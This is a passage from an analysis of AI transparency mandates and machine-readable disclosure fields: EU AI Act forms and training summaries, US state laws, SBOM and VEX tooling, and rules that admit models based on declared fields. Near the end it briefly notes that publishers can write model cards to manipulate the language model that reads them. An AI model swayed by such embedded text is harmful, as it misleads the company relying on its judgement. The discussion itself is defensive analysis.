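| Duty | What the developer provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | a Word form, mostly prose, or an equivalent | in force |
| EU summary of training content | a Word template with tick-boxes and prose | in force for newer models |
| EU database of high-risk systems | entries in a machine-readable database | main group starts December 2027 |
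| California's SB 53 | published prose | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | published prose | starts January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | published prose, with audits from 2028 | starts January 2027 |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary code of practice includes a form for doing so. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies that don't sign must still document their models and show in some other way that they comply.

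The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick-boxes for the types of data used and number fields for things like energy use, but many of its fields are for prose, such as a recommended 400 words on the training process. It also divides information between three audiences: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The AI Office can request the total number of parameters to two significant figures, while the companies get one of eight size ranges. The form does specify the total, which avoids one ambiguity about mixture-of-experts models.

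The form would be of little use in a release gate. Authorities can request the model's fingerprint, but companies building on the model don't receive it. The training compute figure isn't intended for those companies either, and the form has no field for a safety score. Outsiders can't count the completed forms because developers don't have to publish them.

### The public summary of training content

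Developers must publish the summary of training content using the Commission's template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must list the large public datasets it used, name its web crawlers, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Larkspur-2's "public web text to June 2025" would not be enough. A developer that keeps training the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

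The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, which makes it possible to see what the duty achieved without enforcement. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models since the template came out. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has continued the count. The figures below come from the January study, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its more recent *GPAI Training Transparency*.

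| Count | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4 | not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Enforcement probably explains much of the increase, since the legal duty hadn't changed. Some developers had already published in the months before August, perhaps because they knew the date was coming. The share of summaries found has not improved since August, when it was 66%, and was 63% in the later count. These shares are rough, because one summary can cover several models and the list of missing summaries is preliminary.

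Quality is a bigger problem. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 questions for checking a summary, such as whether it gave a contact address and whether its answers were clear. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not presented as the official summary, scored 33%. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

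In its later grades, the AI Accountability Lab gave the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a C or C+ for transparency. The August review found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. No developer listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Some described their filters for illegal content with wording such as "may use", which leaves open whether they filtered anything. The grades depend on the researchers' judgement of what the law requires, but anyone can check whether a summary lists the domains.

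These summaries are also hard to process with software. Maynard, a blogger who has been collecting them into a dataset, reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that there is no central register. Companies published the same template as ordinary PDFs, fillable PDFs, a text file and an interactive web page. Maynard had to search the web page's code for the answers.

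The tick-boxes are easier to compare but often uninformative. Every developer in Maynard's collection ticked "publicly available datasets". The largest size band for text is "more than 10 trillion" tokens, so SmolLM3, a small open model, falls in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro. The box for user data was more useful because OpenAI and Meta ticked it and the small open projects didn't. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed any of these answers.

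The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines. A developer that fails to publish a summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers began. These powers make false statements riskier for developers, but the Office still has to know which statements to question.

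### The database of high-risk systems

Registration in the EU's database is the only duty in the table that clearly involves machine-readable data. Under Article 71 of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, the public information in the database should be "easily navigable and machine-readable". Providers enter most of the data and have to keep their entries up to date, while public authorities register the systems they use. The fields include the provider's contact details and the system's intended purpose.

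It is too early to judge how well this works. The duties for the main group of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* is still labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept.

The Omnibus also changed what information providers must register. Some providers decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list isn't high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems, but Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the final law kept the requirement and reduced the number of fields. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that having fewer fields will make it harder to track AI systems across countries. The concern is reasonable, since these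 are the entries where an outsider might most want to check the provider's reasoning. A short record is still much better than none, because a researcher can at least find out whom to ask.

### Three US state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. The report covers matters such as intended uses and, for the largest companies, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers publish these documents on their own websites, and the law sets no file format, so a program would have to interpret the prose.

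SB 53 regulates the truth of disclosures more than their format. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That may be too little to meet the deterrence condition for a company with billions at stake, especially if detection is unlikely. The law also protects whistleblowers, which could raise the chance of detecting false statements about facts that only employees know.

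New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. Of the three laws, it comes closest to giving buyers the kind of independent check that auditors give readers of company accounts. How useful it is for automated decisions will depend on whether auditors publish specific findings or a general opinion.

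### The UK's recording standard

A mandatory rule can have little effect at first. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, is a template public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. It has set headings, but most of the answers are prose. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. That November, *The Guardian* reported that the public register held only nine records and that no central department had added one since the announcement. Another 14 followed in December, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025.

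The requirement was government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and departments faced no fine for ignoring it. The sudden increase came only after public criticism, which may have had more effect than the mandate itself. Even 33 was a small number for a government with so many departments and agencies. Without a separate inventory of the tools in use, nobody could say what share of them the register covered.

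### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

All these laws bind whoever publishes the information. Two browser signals show what difference it makes when a law also binds whoever receives it. The first, Do Not Track, was proposed in 2009 and let a browser send websites a single value meaning the user didn't want to be tracked. The signal was machine-readable, but websites were free to ignore it, and most did. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it did nothing. The standards group working on the signal closed in 2019, citing a lack of adoption.

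Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track. The main difference is that California, Colorado and some other states require many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California, including that it had ignored the signal. Regulators can investigate by visiting a site with the signal switched on and watching where the data goes. P3P, an earlier privacy format, had little such enforcement.

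The comparison supports the use of legal force, but the signal involved is unusually simple. It has one value, the law defines how a business must respond, and outsiders can observe at least some of the result. A law that required companies to reject AI models with a poor safety score would have none of these advantages unless it also specified the test.

### The case for mandates and the objections

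The best argument for a mandate is that voluntary disclosure leaves out the developers that buyers most need to know about. For example, Apertus and a few other open projects published the EU's training summaries early, while the largest companies mostly waited until enforcement was close. A mandate can also make a single format worth supporting, so that software companies build tools and checks for it, as they did when the SEC required XBRL.

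Cost is a common objection, especially for small developers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* only gave more time to comply. The *Omnibus* itself (European Parliament and Council, 2026) acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but attributes it to delays in technical standards and national authorities. A company that has to comply before anyone has defined the disclosure fields must pay lawyers to guess what they mean. Clear definitions would remove some of that cost without weakening the duty to disclose.

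Several of the best training summaries came from small companies and public projects, including Pleias, Apertus and SmolLM3, so small size alone doesn't appear to prevent compliance. But these developers already valued openness and probably had good records. A small company with messier records might find the work much harder. The state laws avoid most of this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so buyers learn nothing new about models from smaller companies.

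Minimal compliance is a more serious objection because there is already evidence of it. Custom tags, vague training summaries and a privacy policy disclosing that a site ignores Do Not Track can all meet a duty, or at least appear to. XBRL's history suggests a partial remedy: publishing automatic checks for specific faults. A program could reject a training summary that names Common Crawl without a version or leaves out the list of domains, but it couldn't tell whether the list was accurate.

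Laws can also lock in definitions that soon become outdated. The EU's size bands stopped distinguishing between leading models within about a year of the template's publication. The AI Office can fix this by revising the template, without changing the AI Act. US accounting updates its definitions more regularly. The SEC's rule requires companies to use a standard list of tags, which changes every year. AI law could work the same way, with the statute setting the duty to disclose and a standards body updating the field definitions on a fixed schedule.

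## Automatic decisions made from disclosed fields

Even an accurate, signed record has no effect until a consumer writes a rule that acts on it. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a working rule that reads an AI bill of materials and can refuse a model because of its licence. The rule runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of computers. Kyverno, a policy tool, checks each program before Kubernetes starts it. For a program that uses a model, the check goes like this:

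1. Kyverno confirms that the model comes from the site's own store and that the request identifies it by its fingerprint.
2. It checks that the site's operator has signed the model.
3. It looks for an AI bill of materials signed with the same key.
4. It opens the bill and looks for a component of type "machine-learning-model" with an Apache-2.0 or MIT licence.
5. If any check fails, Kubernetes refuses to start the program and reports which rule it broke.

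Mikhalev runs the policy daily on one program that should start and six that shouldn't. In one case, the model had a valid signature from the trusted key, but the rule blocked it because its bill of materials listed GPL version 3, which the site doesn't allow.

A bill with no licence also fails. But as published, the rule needs only one model in the bill to have one allowed licence, so a bill listing an MIT model and a GPL model would pass. The operator's signature means that the site's own staff approved the licence entry. If they copied it from an incorrect model card, the rule will still admit the model.

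Rules already in use seem to rely mostly on fields that identify a component or give its terms of use. Mikhalev's uses the source, fingerprint, signature and licence. Software companies also run vulnerability scanners, which use component names and versions to stop a release automatically when a component has a serious known flaw. Rules that act on claims about a model's safety seem to exist mainly as proposals, such as the release gates that Red Hat's staff suggested.

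### The precedent of software bills of materials

There don't seem to be any studies of how well such rules work for AI models. The nearest precedent is ordinary software, where a program called a generator lists the packages in a product and a scanner looks up each package's name and version in databases of known vulnerabilities. Names and versions should be among the easiest fields to get right, since they are factual and software can fill them in.

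Different generators still produce very different lists. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each list with the project's lock file, where a package manager records the exact version of everything it installs.

| | cdxgen | Syft | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages found | 99% | 44% | 33% |
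| Rust packages found | 99% | 100% | 84% |
| Listed JavaScript packages with a licence | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Listed Rust packages with a licence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed packages with a supplier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out development packages, which programmers use to build or test a product. That can be reasonable, but Syft did it inconsistently. It omitted all 4,930 development packages in one project managed with npm but included every development package in projects managed with Yarn and pnpm. Prado and colleagues mostly blame the standards, which specify how to describe a package but not which packages to list.

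A licence rule would give different results depending on which tool generated the package list. A rule that rejected blank licence fields would reject every package in Trivy's lists. When a project had no lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, so a scanner would find no vulnerabilities in it.

These differences carry over into the vulnerability reports. *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* (O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,303 Docker images, which package a program with the other software it needs. When only the SBOM generator changed, the scanner Grype reported the same number of vulnerabilities for just 2% of the images. The average difference was more than 440 vulnerabilities, and the largest was over 7,000. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites similar work in which nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable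 packages in the same application.

Double counting inflates some of these gaps. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) found that some scanners report a vulnerability again for every package built from the same source code. But it also found that some scanners miss many vulnerabilities. Trivy and the tools from Anchore and Google found all 261 known vulnerabilities in 20 popular images based on Debian Linux, while Docker's tool found 198, Amazon's 63 and Microsoft's 11.

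One company's scanner often found nothing when it read an inventory from another company's generator. One reason is that the scanner Trivy ignores most of the standard package identifier and looks for the name and version in an optional field, in its own format. Both programs can accept the file as valid SPDX even when the scanner fails to find the package names and versions it needs.

In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) gave seven scanners 16 specially written software bills of materials. Several scanners failed on valid files without any warning, and a consumer could easily mistake such a failure for a clean result. The researchers point out that scanners report only the vulnerabilities they find, so an empty report can't establish that a product is secure.

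Better input can solve part of the problem. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran Syft and Trivy on lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two generators' package lists matched each other and the lock files perfectly on names and versions. Prado and colleagues also used lock files, but a slightly newer version of Trivy missed 16% of their Rust packages, so the perfect match may depend on the version or set-up. Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, took a similar approach, building a generator into Python's standard installer, which made vulnerability reports much more accurate.

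Even with accurate inventories, Zhou and colleagues confirmed only nine of the 113 reported vulnerabilities they checked by hand in 16 projects. The main reason was that the projects contained the flawed packages but never ran the flawed code. An automatic rule that blocked every project with a reported vulnerability would have blocked all 16, though only four had a real one. The sample is small, but it shows that a package's name and version aren't enough to tell whether a product is at risk.

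### VEX and the 2026 minimum elements

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for supplying the missing information. A VEX statement identifies a product, a vulnerability and a status. A supplier whose product never runs the flawed code can give the status as "not affected", and a scanner can then suppress the alert.

Relying on a VEX status can save a lot of work if the consumer trusts the supplier. But Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only communicates a judgement without verifying it, and that someone at the supplier still has to do the analysis. Suppliers also have an incentive to misreport the status, because "not affected" can get a product past a gate and a customer without the source code may be unable to check it.

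Tools that automatically generate VEX reports also produce inconsistent results. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven of them on 48 Docker images and got totals ranging from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities. The two most similar tools, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of their combined findings. Tools that used similar vulnerability databases tended to produce more similar results. Since these tools work largely by matching packages to databases, the study is better evidence about scanners than about the judgements suppliers make by hand.

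In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the 2021 US list of minimum elements for an SBOM. Ten of the 17 data fields are new, including the licence, the fingerprint and the author's signature. Another new field records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the software's build. The agencies also ask for every component, including components of components, while the 2021 list covered only the top level. They renamed "supplier" to "component producer" because people had disagreed about whether the old term included distributors.

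The most useful change for automatic rules is that an author who leaves out a required value should now state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A consumer might run its own test if the value is unknown and question the supplier if it is withheld.

CISA and its partners are more optimistic about SBOM accuracy than the research justifies. They expect that recipients can rule out a vulnerability if the SBOM doesn't list the affected component. If the generator finds a third of the packages, that conclusion would often be wrong. The new fields for the generator's name and version at least show which tool made the list, but the guidance excludes methods for checking accuracy and completeness.

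### How much a declared pass is worth

Suppose a company considers 1,000 models, 50 of them unsafe, and admits every model whose developer declares that it passed a safety test. If developers declare a pass for 99% of the 950 safe models, the company admits about 940 of them. The value of the rule then depends on how many of the 50 unsafe models it also admits.

If 10% of the unsafe models declare a pass, the company admits five of them, about 0.5% of the roughly 945 models it admits. With no check, 5% of admitted models would be unsafe, so the rule cuts the risk to about a tenth of that.

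If 90% of the unsafe models declare a pass, the company admits about 985 models, of which 45 (4.6%) are unsafe. The rule then achieves almost nothing, because it rejects only 14 or 15 models, and about two-thirds of those are safe.

Safe models have a declared pass equally often in both cases, so their high pass rate is not evidence that the field works. A declared pass is informative to the extent that safe models have one more often than unsafe models. Safe models are 9.9 times as likely to have one in the first case and 1.1 times as likely in the second. Internet Explorer's cookie filter was closer to the second case, since it accepted nearly every privacy policy, faulty or not.

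The first case may not last, because a company's own rule gives developers a reason to declare a pass. To estimate how often unsafe models are declared to have passed, the company would have to test a random sample of models with a declared pass and, ideally, some without one.

### Blank fields

Now suppose the field is blank for 40% of both the safe and the unsafe models, which is 380 safe models and 20 unsafe ones. The records for the other 600 models show a pass or a fail at the same rates as before.

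| Treatment of blanks | Models admitted | Unsafe if 10% of unsafe models declare a pass | Unsafe if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blanks in the records | 945 to 985 | 5 (0.5%) | 45 (4.6%) |
| Blank counts as a fail | 567 to 591 | 3 (0.5%) | 27 (4.6%) |
| Blank counts as a pass | 967 to 991 | 23 (2.4%) | 47 (4.7%) |

When the declarations are mostly honest, treating blanks as a pass makes the admitted models more than four times as likely to be unsafe. Treating them as a fail keeps out another 20 unsafe models but rejects 380 safe ones. A company with plenty of models to choose from might accept that, while one that needs a rare type of medical model might not. When most unsafe models declare a pass, how blanks are treated makes little difference to the share of admitted models that are unsafe.

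Developers will also respond to the rule. If blanks pass, a developer with a bad result can leave the field empty. If all 50 unsafe models did this, all 50 would get in. The company would then be slightly worse off than with no check, since it would still reject a few safe models. If blanks fail, the same developers have a reason to declare a false pass, which moves the company's results towards those in the right-hand column.

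A third option is to have a person review each model with a blank field. At half an hour each, 400 reviews would take 200 hours. If the reviewers caught 18 of the 20 unsafe models and approved all the safe ones, the company would admit about 949 models in the first case, and only 0.5% would be unsafe. It would get nearly all the benefit of the strict rule without losing the 380 safe models. But the reviewers would need to run tests or get more information from developers, because a blank field gives them nothing to judge.

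### Six premises at 90%

The usefulness of a declared pass depends on six premises, from the field being filled in to the rule for missing and wrong values being sensible. If each premise holds 90% of the time and they are independent, all six hold 53% of the time (0.9^6). For all six to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

The premises probably aren't independent, because a developer who neglects to fill in the fields may also neglect to define them properly or update the record. If each premise fails for 10% of records, all six hold for 90% of records when the failures all fall on the same ones, but for only 40% when every failure affects a different record.

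Some pressures also make one premise more likely to hold and another less likely. For example, rejecting blanks leads to fuller but less truthful records. So 53% is a useful warning about how quickly small faults add up, but it isn't an estimate for any real set of records.

A failed premise doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If Larkspur-2's true score is 0.91, the inflated 0.93 still puts it on the correct side of the company's threshold.

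### Which decisions fields can support

Some decisions need much less from a field than others. The table ranks four kinds, starting with the least demanding.

| Decision | What it needs from the field | Example | Effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and inventory | a value in most records, with roughly the same meaning | find every model based on Larkspur-1 | a missed or irrelevant result |
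| Routing to a human | some connection with risk | send models with no safety test to a reviewer | wasted time, or a risky model that skips review |
| Blocking on a checkable fact | a clear definition and a way to verify it | refuse a file whose fingerprint doesn't match | a good model stays out until someone corrects the record |
| Admitting on a claimed quality | all six premises | admit Larkspur-2 because its score is at least 0.9 | an unsafe model reaches customers |

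Search works with incomplete records because each match is useful by itself. When someone discovers a flaw in Larkspur-1, a company can quickly find the products whose records list it as the base model. But the search can't prove that no other product uses it. An inventory used for safety recalls therefore needs much more complete records than one used for browsing.

Routing cases to human reviewers also tolerates errors, provided that the reviewers have enough time and information. In *Policy Cards*, a rule for an AI agent can have one of three effects: allow, deny or "require_escalation". A company could use the same three outcomes when deciding whether to admit a model, escalating records with blanks, borderline scores or contradictory values. It would also need to send reviewers a random sample of records that look good, or developers could learn which values avoid scrutiny.

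Automatic blocking is safest when the disclosed value is against the publisher's interest. A developer has little reason to list the GPL falsely, so Mikhalev's rule will probably block few models by mistake. The licence field is weaker evidence for admitting a model, because permissive labels often omit restrictions on the underlying data or models. A company could reasonably automate refusals and have a lawyer check the licences of the models it most depends on.

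The most demanding use is admitting a model based on a claimed quality, because the publisher benefits from the claim. A signed result from an independent tester would help, but only if the company knows which test the tester ran and has evidence that models that score well on it are safer in the company's own use.

### Whether language models make fields unnecessary

Model licences often appear only in what Mikhalev calls "a card meant for people". A current language model can read such a card in seconds, so developers arguably no longer need to fill in structured fields.

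Much of this argument is right. A test score in the middle of a paragraph would no longer count as missing, and consumers could read each developer's document without a crosswalk. A language model could also use details that a short record leaves out, such as a footnote marking 0.93 as the best of eight runs. Developers already write most of this material, so they wouldn't have to do any extra work.

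The usual objection to having language models extract values from prose is that they are inconsistent, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. Two models, or the same model on two occasions, might extract different values from one paragraph, and a supplier whose product passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday would reasonably complain. A fixed rule applied to a fixed field gives the same answer every time. However, conventional programs also disagreed badly about software inventories, and a company can keep using one version of a language model, save the values it extracts with supporting quotations, and apply an ordinary rule to them.

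Liability is a better reason to keep fields. A developer who enters 0.93 in a field defined as "share of harmful requests refused" has made a specific claim. If the customer's software infers that number from a vague paragraph, the developer can say the software misread the paragraph. Laws can also prohibit misleading prose, as a California law does for statements about catastrophic risk, but a defined field leaves less room to argue about what the developer claimed.

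The most serious problem is that publishers can write text to influence the language model that reads it, as the publisher of one malicious agent card did. Subtler persuasion, such as a confident account of a weak test, may be harder to catch. Numbers and entries from a fixed list leave almost no room for this, but a structured record can also contain free-text fields, which have the same weakness.

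A company can reduce the risk by having the language model extract only a few named values and leaving the decision to a separate rule. The fields are still structured, but the company fills them in instead of the publisher. The values are then the company's interpretation, which brings back the liability problem.

Language models are probably most useful alongside fields the developer has filled in. If Larkspur-2's card gives a score of 0.88 but its record has 0.93, a language model can detect the difference and send the case to a person. It could also check whether two scores are defined the same way before a rule compares them. The company can do both without letting a language model decide from a card whether to admit a model.
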